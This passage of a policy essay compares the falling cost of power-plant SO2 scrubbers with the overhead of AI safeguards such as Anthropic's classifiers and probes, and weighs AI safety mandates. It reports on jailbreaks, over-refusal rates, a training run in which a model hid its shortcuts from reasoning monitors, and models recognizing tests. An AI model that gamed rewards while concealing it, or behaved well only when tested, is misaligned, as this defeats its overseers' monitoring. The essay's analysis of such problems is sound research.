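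Even the plants that India did not exempt have been slow to comply. A petitioner asked the Supreme Court to set deadlines for installing scrubbers and getting them working at all "category A" plants, which are still subject to the requirement. On September 8, 2026, according to webindia123's *SC asks petitioner to approach NGT on FGD systems in thermal plants* (2026), the court told the petitioner to take the case to the National Green Tribunal, the country's environmental court.

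## Measuring the cost of AI safety techniques in the same way

The closest AI equivalent to the price of a scrubber is *safety overhead*, the extra cost, delay or loss of usefulness that a safety technique causes in an AI system. AI researchers often call it the alignment tax. Developers have published enough figures to compare one technique at two dates, but not enough to fit a learning curve.

### The parts of safety overhead

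Extra computation is the easiest part of the cost to measure. A safeguard that reads every request uses processors that the developer could otherwise use to serve customers. Researchers usually report this extra computation as a percentage of the cost of running the model.

Besides costing money, a safeguard can make users wait for it to finish. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two safety models of the same size. The older one took 792 milliseconds to check a request, while the newer one took 57 and was slightly more accurate.

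Safeguards also refuse some harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts any unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined, because the user loses the answer either way. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless test prompts. Adding a guard model raised the rate to 26 percent, an overhead of 18 percentage points. One stack of several safeguards refused 83 percent. Refusal rates on ordinary traffic are far lower, but the result shows why researchers should test safeguards in the combination that a developer uses.

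Some techniques reduce a model's capability. For example, training a model to avoid dangerous subjects can make it worse at harmless tasks. A separate filter leaves the model unchanged, so it reduces capability only by blocking answers.

The last part of the cost is staff time for writing the rules, preparing training data, attacking the system to find its weaknesses and investigating complaints. Published overhead percentages usually leave this out.

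### Counterparts for the scrubber measures

| Scrubber measure | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilowatt | Extra computation as a share of the cost of running the model | It is mostly a running cost, not a construction cost |
| Cumulative capacity | Requests screened, or safeguards separately developed | Developers can copy software without building anything |
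| Removal efficiency | Share of attacks stopped | Attackers adapt |
| A standard job | A fixed model, sample of traffic, set of attacks and refusal rate | Models and attacks soon go out of date |

A utility spends most of a scrubber's cost before the plant removes any SO₂, but a developer pays once to train a filter and then pays for computation on every request. Taylor's 17 percent learning rate for scrubber running costs may therefore be a closer precedent for filters than the 11 percent rate for construction.

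Cumulative capacity has no good counterpart in AI safety. Each scrubber was a separate construction project, so engineers could apply what they had learned from the last one. But a developer can extend a filter from one million users to two million by copying it. The developer may discover new attacks and false alarms in the extra traffic, or may learn nothing. The number of separately developed safeguards would be a better measure of experience, but nobody seems to publish a count.

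Removal efficiency is also harder to define for an AI filter than for a scrubber. Attackers look for ways around a filter, so a blocking rate measured against last year's attacks may be too optimistic for this year's. The rate also depends on how sensitive the developer makes the filter. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built at the company Reflection AI. It caught 93 percent of harmful passages when it was allowed to flag up to 5 percent of harmless sessions, but only 65 percent when the limit was 1 percent.

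For this reason, a cost figure means little without both the level of protection and the rate of refusals that came with it. The refusal rate can't be used as a measure of protection, either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they wrongly refused between 0.26 and 40.70 percent of harmless prompts. Those rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful prompts.

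The design studies for scrubbers always estimated the cost of the same standard job. An AI version would have to keep both the model and the traffic constant, because *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the same defense can cause very different numbers of wrongful refusals on different models. But if a developer kept testing on a 2025 model, its measurements would soon be for a model nobody used.

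### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The best published example is the constitutional classifier, a separate model that Anthropic uses a set of written rules to train to recognize dangerous content. It screens requests and answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

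Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a prototype that resisted attacks well but refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Their improved version, which used smaller classifiers, added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent.

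A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a system that used less compute and compared it with their own version of the older one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1 percent.

| Measure | Older system | 2026 system | Same basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
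| Overhead, as first reported | 23.7% of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 1% of running Claude Opus 4.0 | No |
| Overhead, older system = 100 | 100 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Refusals, as first reported | 0.38 points, on 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of one month's traffic | No |
| Refusals, both from the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 0.050% | Roughly |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0051 | Roughly |

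The 23.7 and 1 percent in the first row refer to different models, so they don't show how far the cost of the safeguards fell. Opus 4.0 cost five times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at list prices, so the same classifier would be a much smaller share of its cost. The second row is a better guide because it directly compares the computation the two safeguards use, which fell by about 97 percent.

Refusals fell much less. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. In the 2026 paper's own comparison, the drop is 32 percent. The 0.38 percent figure comes from only 19 conversations in 5,000, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a broader set of rules, the system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also tested two intermediate designs that refused less than the final one, at 0.038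 and 0.036 percent, so the last round of savings came with a few more refusals. The 2026 paper's figures count every refusal, including justified ones.

The evidence that protection improved is encouraging but thin. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the older system and 1 in about 198,000 on the new one. At the older rate, they would have found about 3.7 in the new system on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the test questions between trials. Still, four of the jailbreaks against the older system worked on every test question, and none did against the new one. Protection probably improved, and there is no sign that Anthropic saved money by weakening it.

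### Where the savings came from

The computation required rose before it fell, as the cost of scrubbers had. Anthropic first replaced the older pair of classifiers with a single one that read each answer together with the request. This closed some gaps but needed 50 percent more computation.

The next design used two stages. A small classifier screened everything and passed about 10 percent of exchanges to a larger one, which made the final decision. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because it refused nothing itself. The system used less than a fifth as much computation as the single classifier. However, a newer and more efficient model in the second stage accounted for a threefold reduction, so the two-stage design contributed a factor of only about two.

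The final design replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the cost fell by another factor of eight.

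Anthropic researchers had been working toward this for some time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a simple probe could match a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the protected model, while adding almost no computation.

### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a similar design for a different danger, training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Its weighted error rate was 2.6 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Using a probe and sending only the uncertain cases to Flash produced slightly fewer errors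 than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

The probe's refusals would affect some users more than others. It wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 percent of legitimate questions about cybersecurity. An average over all traffic would greatly understate how often security professionals would be wrongly refused.

The study also shows how much development costs can vary. Training a probe on very long documents cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The team avoided most of that expense by finding designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones, with an error rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for training on long documents. A measure that counted only the cost of running the probe would leave out this saving.

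Google has deployed probes like these in public versions of Gemini. But the paper compares two techniques at one date, as an engineer might compare wet and dry scrubbers, so it doesn't show a cost falling over time.

Both companies calculated that a probe costs almost nothing, but counting arithmetic operations understates the cost. Alfano and colleagues measured their probe on a working system that served 64 users at once from four processors. When the probe shared one of those processors, the system's output fell by 4.8 percent, and the typical wait for the first word of an answer rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6 percent, but it required 25 percent more hardware, so output per processor fell by about 20 percent. A large company could probably reduce that loss by sharing the probe's processor among several copies of the model.

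### Deployment without a mandate

No law specifically required Anthropic or Google to use these safeguards. Sharma and colleagues describe their work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not mandate classifiers or set a standard for how well they must work.

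Anthropic reduced its classifiers' computing overhead and refusals without a mandate. It had its own reasons to do so, since it paid for the extra computation and risked annoying customers with refusals. Cunningham and colleagues say that these problems had limited the use of the first version. This case doesn't show whether a company without a policy like Anthropic's would have deployed the classifiers at all.

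### Why two dates don't give a learning rate

Any two points lie exactly on a line, so a learning curve fitted to two dates will look perfect but leaves no data for estimating the error.

Even the slope is unknown for these classifiers, because nobody has published a suitable measure of experience. If the overhead fell from 100 to 3.5, as in the 2026 paper, the learning rate depends entirely on how many times experience doubled during that fall.

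| Assumed growth in experience | Doublings | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3 | 67% |
| 32-fold | 5 | 49% |
| About 1,000-fold | 10 | 28% |

One measure, calculated from the 2026 paper, is the total number of attempts testers made to break the four systems. It grew from about 695,000 to 1.69 million, or 1.3 doublings, which implies a learning rate of 93 percent. That rate is hard to believe, because it would mean that another two doublings would nearly eliminate the remaining cost.

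Using all four of Anthropic's designs as data points would not help much, because they differ in kind. Most of the saving came from switching from a classifier to a probe, which a developer can do only once.

The starting point matters too, as it did for scrubbers. The 2025 prototype used classifiers as large as the model they guarded. It would have added about 89 percent to the cost of each request, by the method Sharma and colleagues used for their later system. A curve starting there would begin almost four times as high as one starting at 23.7 percent.

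### Cheaper safeguards or cheaper computing

Overhead can also fall in dollars because computing has become cheaper. Sharma and colleagues calculated their 2025 overhead figures from Anthropic's list prices, so those figures show how to separate the two effects.

The average request contained about 19,300 input tokens and produced about 600 output tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so answering the request cost about 6.7 cents. The classifiers read the same text at $0.80 per million tokens, the price of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and cost about 1.6 cents. Dividing 1.6 by 6.7 gives the published overhead of about 24 percent.

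If Anthropic had halved all its prices, screening would have cost 0.8 cents, and a curve in dollars would have shown a 50 percent improvement, but the overhead would still have been 24 percent of the model's cost. That share is the better measure of progress in safety because a general fall in prices doesn't affect it.

The input price of Anthropic's top model fell by two-thirds in six months, from $15 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.0 in May 2025 to $5 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. If a safeguard's overhead had stayed at 1 percent of that price, its cost in dollars would also have fallen by two-thirds, without any improvement in the safeguard.

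Percentages can also overstate how much the cost of screening fell. At list prices, the average request would have cost about 34 cents on Opus 4.0, and 1 percent of that is about a third of a cent. The dollar cost of screening therefore fell by a factor of about five from 1.6 cents in 2025. The published percentages fell by a factor of 24 because the second is a share of a much more expensive model's cost. Neither factor matches the 29-fold fall in computation that Cunningham and colleagues report, partly because "roughly 1 percent" is rounded and partly because list prices include a profit margin and need not follow computing costs.

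The share also changes with the kind of request, because output costs much more to generate than to screen. For a request with 5,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, the 2025 classifiers would have added only about 9 percent. If customers began asking for longer answers, the overhead would seem to fall even though the safeguard hadn't changed.

Falling computing prices can produce a convincing but false learning curve, as Nordhaus's objection implies. Suppose the price of computing halves every year while the number of screened requests quadruples. The dollar cost per request then halves with every two doublings of experience, which looks like a 29 percent learning rate even if nobody improves the safeguard.

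Using the share of running costs removes this error but leaves a subtler one. General progress in AI can also lower that share, because it produces small models that do the work of larger ones, and developers can build cheaper classifiers from them. The threefold saving from Anthropic's newer second-stage model lowered the safety overhead, but it came at least partly from this general progress and probably owed little to experience with safeguards.

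### Records for a credible curve

An AI curve would need many more cost estimates than the five behind the scrubber curve, preferably from several developers and at regular intervals. For each one, a researcher would need to record:

- The computation the safeguard uses, in processor time as well as dollars, with the model it protects and the prices on that date. Measurements on a working system are better than counts of arithmetic operations.
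- The cost of the same standard job every time, with a fixed sample of requests. When the protected model becomes obsolete, the researcher should measure the old and new models side by side for a period, so that the two series can be joined.
- Protection against an unchanged set of old attacks and against new attacks by testers with the same time, skill and rewards. The old set shows whether the safeguard has got worse, and the new one shows whether attackers have overtaken it.
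- Refusals of harmless requests, after people have checked a sample, with separate figures for groups such as chemists and security researchers. The record should include the rate for the same model without the safeguard.
- The added delay, for typical users and for those who wait longest, and the model's scores on ordinary tasks with and without the safeguard.
- Spending on staff, outside testers, training data and training runs, including work on designs that the developer abandoned.
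- Several measures of experience, such as requests screened, attacks investigated and safeguards separately developed. The researcher should choose among them before seeing which gives the best fit.
- The date and reason for each deployment, whether a law, a company policy or a customer's demand, along with public and private spending on the relevant research.

The dates would make it possible to test whether overhead falls faster during bursts of deployment or falls at the general pace of improvements in computing. The scrubber data were too sparse for this test.

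## Judging whether an AI safety mandate would lower costs

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the scrubber figures to AI safety techniques. The closest works use other historical examples. Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, compares S.B. 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, with earlier safety rules that failed to prevent harm or caused new problems. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) argues for rewards instead of mandates, using seat belts, drugs for rare diseases and energy-efficient appliances as examples.

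Anyone who wants to carry the scrubber result over to AI therefore has to build the argument from its parts. It needs five premises:

1. A safety technique exists that works, even if it costs a lot.
2. An outsider can measure how well it works, as a monitor in a smokestack measures SO₂.
3. Wider use produces lessons that spread between companies.
4. The rule binds, and someone enforces it.
5. There is enough time for the cost to fall.

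If all five conditions hold, a mandate should make the technique cheaper sooner than companies would on their own. If any of them fails, the scrubber record is a poor reason to expect savings, though the mandate may still be worth having because its main purpose is to prevent harm.

### A technique that already works

American scrubbers in 1971 removed about 75 percent of the SO₂ and broke down often, so a technology does not have to be highly effective or reliable to count as working. Filters against misuse, such as Anthropic's classifiers, already meet this standard. They stop most attacks in testing, and companies run them in commercial products.

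The full cost of these filters is less clear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints an online exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's biological safeguards among the steps that were "very costly to us commercially". That is hard to reconcile with a computing overhead of about 1 percent, unless most of the cost comes from customers who leave because the filters block their work. Amodei was defending the company's record and had a reason to stress its sacrifices. Still, a cost curve that tracked only computation could omit the largest cost.

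The premise fails when the task is to show that a model has no hidden aims, meaning goals its developer did not intend and ordinary testing does not reveal. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Arbel concludes that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI", despite listing sensible practices such as hiring people to attack a model before release and using one model to audit another.

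The scrubber in EPA's own full-scale tests fell short of the 1971 limit, but it came close, and some manufacturers were willing to guarantee better results. A supporter of mandates can cite this to argue that technology-forcing rules exist for requirements that current technology can't yet meet. But an agency that demanded proof that an AI system had no hidden aims would have no comparable prototype, and it is hard to see what measurable result a supplier could guarantee.

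Such a rule would in practice halt the most advanced development until someone found a way to comply. Some people would welcome that, and Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want to slow AI development soon. A halt would also give companies a strong reason to invest in the problem, much as the prospect of national standards led to scrubber patents before any standard took effect. But companies would not gain the kind of operating experience that lowered scrubbers' running costs, because they would have no such systems in operation. The agency would also still have to be able to tell whether a company's method worked.

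### Performance that an outsider can measure

A stack monitor measures how much sulfur dioxide a plant emits, and the gas behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Tests of misuse filters come reasonably close to this kind of measurement, because an outsider can send a filter a set of attacks and a set of harmless requests and count the mistakes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate evaluations of how much dangerous material the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack.

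For loss of control, the same report gives a "holistic assessment" with a section on its key assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly states its conclusions in words. It calls unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior "very unlikely", based on four arguments that individually support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model's goals or behavior differ from what its developer intended.) Together, the arguments can support the stronger conclusion only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and these might. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognized tests could look safe in several of them.

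Outside reviewers have had trouble with this too. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that models' awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment (METR, 2026). In May, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low (METR, 2026).

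In the most relevant review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

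A power plant can have low emissions because it is burning very little coal. An inspector who measured them would learn almost nothing about the scrubber, and the result would no longer apply once the plant ran at full load. Similarly, if AI models are safe mainly because they are weak, a finding that they are safe will stop being valid as they become more capable.

The reviewers also depended on the company for their evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for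 automated research. Under the 1971 standard, the equivalent question about a power plant could be answered by measuring whether its emissions were above 1.2 pounds.

Training can also make safety measurements less reliable. Many developers monitor the reasoning a model writes while it works, since the model may openly discuss shortcuts there, such as ways to get a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

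A regulator who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement, as would one who measured SO₂ only near a tall stack. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have also put pressure on their models' reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

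A badly chosen mandate could put this pressure on every developer. If the law limited misbehavior that shows up in written reasoning, developers would have a reason to train against that measure, and could end up with models that misbehave just as much but leave less evidence. If the law instead set a target for safety benchmark scores, a company might meet it simply by releasing a stronger model, since studies cited by Arbel found that these scores rise with a model's general capability.

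Measurement may improve once a law depends on it. Early stack monitors had mechanical problems, and the permit program later ran on strict monitoring. But engineers could check a monitor against a gas of known composition. AI researchers can try something similar by giving a model a hidden aim and seeing whether auditors find it. These tests are worth funding, but a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and nobody knows how much easier.

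### Lessons that reach other companies

Lessons about scrubbers spread easily through shared vendors, public research and the EPA's conference. Most utilities were also regional monopolies, so a utility could explain how it had stopped a nozzle from clogging without losing customers.

AI developers compete directly and mostly build their own safeguards. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that legal and social barriers make it hard for developers to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public papers and risk reports. Their researchers read these documents for practical help with training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy a method.

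Confidentiality is strictest where safety evidence also shows how to build stronger AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other companies can't learn from the redacted evidence.

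The premise holds better for filters. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have all published work on probes, so any developer can now read how to build one. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and so raises the standard for the others. The published probe designs are a fair example of this. Unlike scrubber engineers, though, AI developers have to consider that attackers also read their papers, which is the main reason to withhold details.

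Arbel points out another obstacle, which is that when a company publishes a better safety technique, its competitors can use for free what it paid to develop. Arbel suggests letting the inventor charge modest royalties but requiring it to license the technique to everyone on fair terms. A mandate would make such licenses more valuable, since every developer would need some way to comply. It might also attract specialist companies that sell safeguards to many developers. They would be the nearest equivalent to scrubber vendors, who could use what they learned from problems at one plant when designing scrubbers for the next.

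### Current laws and what they require

Most American AI safety laws and bills concern documents and procedures rather than performance. Laws on the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a research group that favors free markets. *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership* (Lyons, 2025) describes Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination as closer to a design rule, but the duties the paper lists are also largely procedural. Developers had to document their efforts to find and remove bias, and businesses using the systems had to write risk policies and assess the systems' effects every year.

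The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would go somewhat further. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports required outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

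An audit can check whether a company follows its own plan, but it creates little demand for better safeguards if the plan sets no level of performance. In this respect American AI law resembles the air pollution acts of the 1960s more than the 1979 scrubber standard. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but it sets no numerical standard either.

Documentation rules can still provide evidence about costs. Economists could test the scrubber learning curve only because utilities had to file annual reports on their spending. Cotra complains that current AI disclosures are too vague to verify or disprove. A disclosure law could require AI developers to report their safeguards' overhead, wrongful refusals and test results in a fixed format.

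Content labeling comes closest to a mandate for a specific technique. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of generative systems so that machines can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible and taking cost into account. That qualification resembles the "adequately demonstrated" test in the Clean Air Act.

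Labeling is also easy to measure. A regulator can generate a thousand images, count how many carry the mark, then crop and compress them and count again. To find out whether the rules lower costs, a researcher would need to compare the cost of marking an image before and after they took effect, using marks that survive the same amount of editing. Durable marks are the costly part, since a metadata tag costs almost nothing but anyone can strip it out. A rule that accepts metadata alone would do little to encourage durable marks, just as the 1971 standard did little to encourage scrubbers at plants that could buy low-sulfur coal.

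Voluntary commitments are a weaker basis for investment because a supplier deciding whether to spend two years on a better safeguard can't count on its customer to keep them. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticism Mowshowitz summarizes, objects that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and both may be right.

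Costs can fall without a binding rule, as Anthropic's did. A mandate would add demand from companies that would otherwise use no safeguard or a cheap, weak one.

### Whether there is time

Estimated construction costs for scrubbers took about twenty years to halve. If costs fall 11 percent with each doubling of experience, halving them takes about six doublings, so each doubling took a little over three years. If experience with an AI safeguard doubled every six months, the same learning rate would halve its cost in three years. Anthropic's classifiers improved much faster than that, mostly because of one design change. Twenty years is probably far too pessimistic for filters, since developers can replace software in days, while a utility had to rebuild ductwork.

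The political part of the scrubber timetable is harder to shorten. Nine years passed between the 1970 amendments and the rule that made scrubbers necessary at every new coal plant, and costs rose for much of that time. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months, because AI systems might suddenly begin to speed up their own development. If so, a mandate that took several years to pass and several more to lower costs could easily come too late.

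One way to gain time is to slow the spread of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported taking a similar step in 2026, when they slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. A slower pace helps only if people use the time to learn something, which again depends on being able to measure the risk.

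Supporters of mandates can also reply that safeguards start protecting people before their costs fall. Early scrubbers reduced pollution while they ran, whatever they cost. If an AI filter prevents a serious attack in its first month, it matters little that a cheaper version would have been available three years later.

### Techniques that fit the precedent

| Premise | Misuse filters | Content labeling | Assurance of no hidden aims |
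|---|---|---|---|
| The technique works | Yes, though determined attackers can get through | Yes, but simple labels are easy to remove | No settled method |
| An outsider can measure it | Largely | Yes, by sampling | Not reliably |
| Lessons spread | Partly, through published designs | Probably, if developers share a standard | Poorly, because much of the evidence is confidential |
| A binding rule exists | No specific requirement | Yes, in China and the EU | No |
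| There is time | Probably | Probably | Unknown |

The scrubber precedent therefore gives moderate support to mandates for filters and labels, but very little to a mandate for assurance that AI systems have no hidden aims. People whose main worry is loss of control need that assurance most.

The scrubber record may still help indirectly. In the 1970s, EPA paid for prototypes and cost studies while engineers were still deciding between rival processes. Research on hidden aims in AI seems to be at that stage or an earlier one, so the public testing may be a more useful precedent than the mandate. The objection to funding research and waiting still applies if a government never says when it will require results.

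### Binding rules, rewards and the risk of acting too early

Cotra supports binding requirements, and thinks lasting control of the risk will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. But she argues that companies and outside investigators first have to publish far more evidence about the risk and how well current methods work. Publishing it would bring in outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast, and let the public judge the evaluators. Publishing evidence first is sensible, though companies may have little reason to release awkward findings until a law requires it.

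Arbel would start with rewards, which are politically easier and might produce the knowledge that a later mandate needs. Arbel would model them on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved drugs over the following decades. These companies already had money, and the credit changed how they spent it. Arbel sees a similar problem in how OpenAI allocates its resources. The company promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave the team only 1 or 2 percent.

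The scrubber record suggests that rewards for developing a technology work poorly without buyers. Even the successful federally funded project at Bailly had led to no further American sales by late 1999. Arbel's proposal partly avoids this problem by also giving customers a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for choosing a certified AI system, which would create a market without forcing anyone to buy. Taxpayers would overpay for a filter with 1 percent overhead, but the credit would not have covered the nearly 24 percent overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system.

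Rewards need measurement as much as mandates do. Arbel's list of properties to certify includes resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves another aim. A government that can't test for that property can't sensibly pay for it either. Arbel would start with simple criteria and update them once or twice a year, which would limit the waste.

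Arbel also uses Volvo to argue that companies can adopt safety measures before regulation requires them. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design, nine years before federal law required belts in new cars. The example shows that a company can lead without a mandate, but it offers less evidence about how fast a voluntary practice spreads, since by Arbel's account wearing such belts took decades to become the norm.

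Critics of early mandates worry that they will lock in poor methods. Lyons argues that design rules make products more alike, which leaves companies fewer ways to compete, and that compliance costs protect large companies from new ones. An essay published by AEI describes an early motoring rule that limited cars to walking pace, although their main advantage over horses was speed. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) argues that companies usually invest too little in innovation already, and that overly strong rules on AI would make this worse and reduce experimentation.

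The scrubber record supports part of this criticism. When the 1979 standard left scrubbers as the only way to comply, inventors largely abandoned coal cleaning, and an exemption protected established plants. An AI law that in 2025 required the classifiers then in use might have discouraged the switch to probes that made classifiers cheap. However, the record can't be used to test Bryan and Teodoridis's argument, because researchers counted inventions in pollution control, and a rule could increase those while reducing innovation in power generation as a whole. Scrubber patents likewise provide no evidence on whether AI safety rules would slow useful progress.

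Lyons would instead regulate what AI systems do, by applying existing law when someone suffers discrimination. This approach suits the harms Lyons discusses, which victims can identify and courts can remedy, but it suits a rare catastrophe much less well, because no lawsuit could undo the damage and the company responsible might be unable to pay.

### Design choices and where they would fail

Performance limits are generally safer than orders to use a particular device. A regulator could require a developer to stop a given share of test attacks while refusing no more than a given share of harmless requests, and let it choose among filters, probes and better training. This works only if developers can't pass the test by training for it. No such test exists for hidden aims in models, so a numerical target there could reward models for looking safe. A rule giving outside investigators access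 to models and evidence would be a better start, though it would not create demand for any particular technique.

Taylor and colleagues' advice to review standards on a fixed schedule also applies to AI, but their example of five years is much too long when a safeguard can change completely in one. Lindsey likewise recommends technical expertise and rules that can adapt. S.B. 1047 would have created a board with some power to redefine which models the law covered. Frequent tightening can backfire, because developers who expect every improvement they report to become next year's minimum have a reason to report fewer.

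A government that issues a mandate should probably also pay for shared testing. As Shawnee did for scrubbers, a public facility could let filter developers make mistakes cheaply and publish what they learn. It would help less with techniques whose details are useful to attackers or reveal how to build stronger models. Those results might have to stay within a small group of companies and evaluators, and Cotra warns that private sharing between developers has proved very difficult.

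Scrubber costs rose early on, when utilities moved to full-sized units too soon, which is a reason to phase in AI safety requirements. A mandate could apply first to a few large developers or the most dangerous uses, and expand once the safeguards had proved effective. But a dangerous capability may arrive before the mandate covers it.

The rule should also cover systems already in use, since exempting old power plants left out the main source of SO₂. This would be easier for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can add a new filter to all of them at once. It would not work for models whose weights (the numbers that define a trained model) people have already downloaded, because users can remove a filter and no regulator can find every copy.

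Charging utilities for each ton of sulfur dioxide they still emitted gave them a reason to exceed the minimum. An AI regulator could similarly fine developers for each serious weakness that independent testers find, with testers putting the same effort into every company. Such fines could improve AI filters, but they would poorly reflect the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, because nobody knows how much one weakness adds to that risk.

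Finally, regulators would have to check that safeguards stay on, since a developer can switch off a filter even more easily than a utility can idle a scrubber. Unannounced tests of the public product, backed by penalties larger than the savings, would catch most of this, but they would miss whatever a company does with a model before releasing it. Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its own policy contains no binding provisions on internal use.
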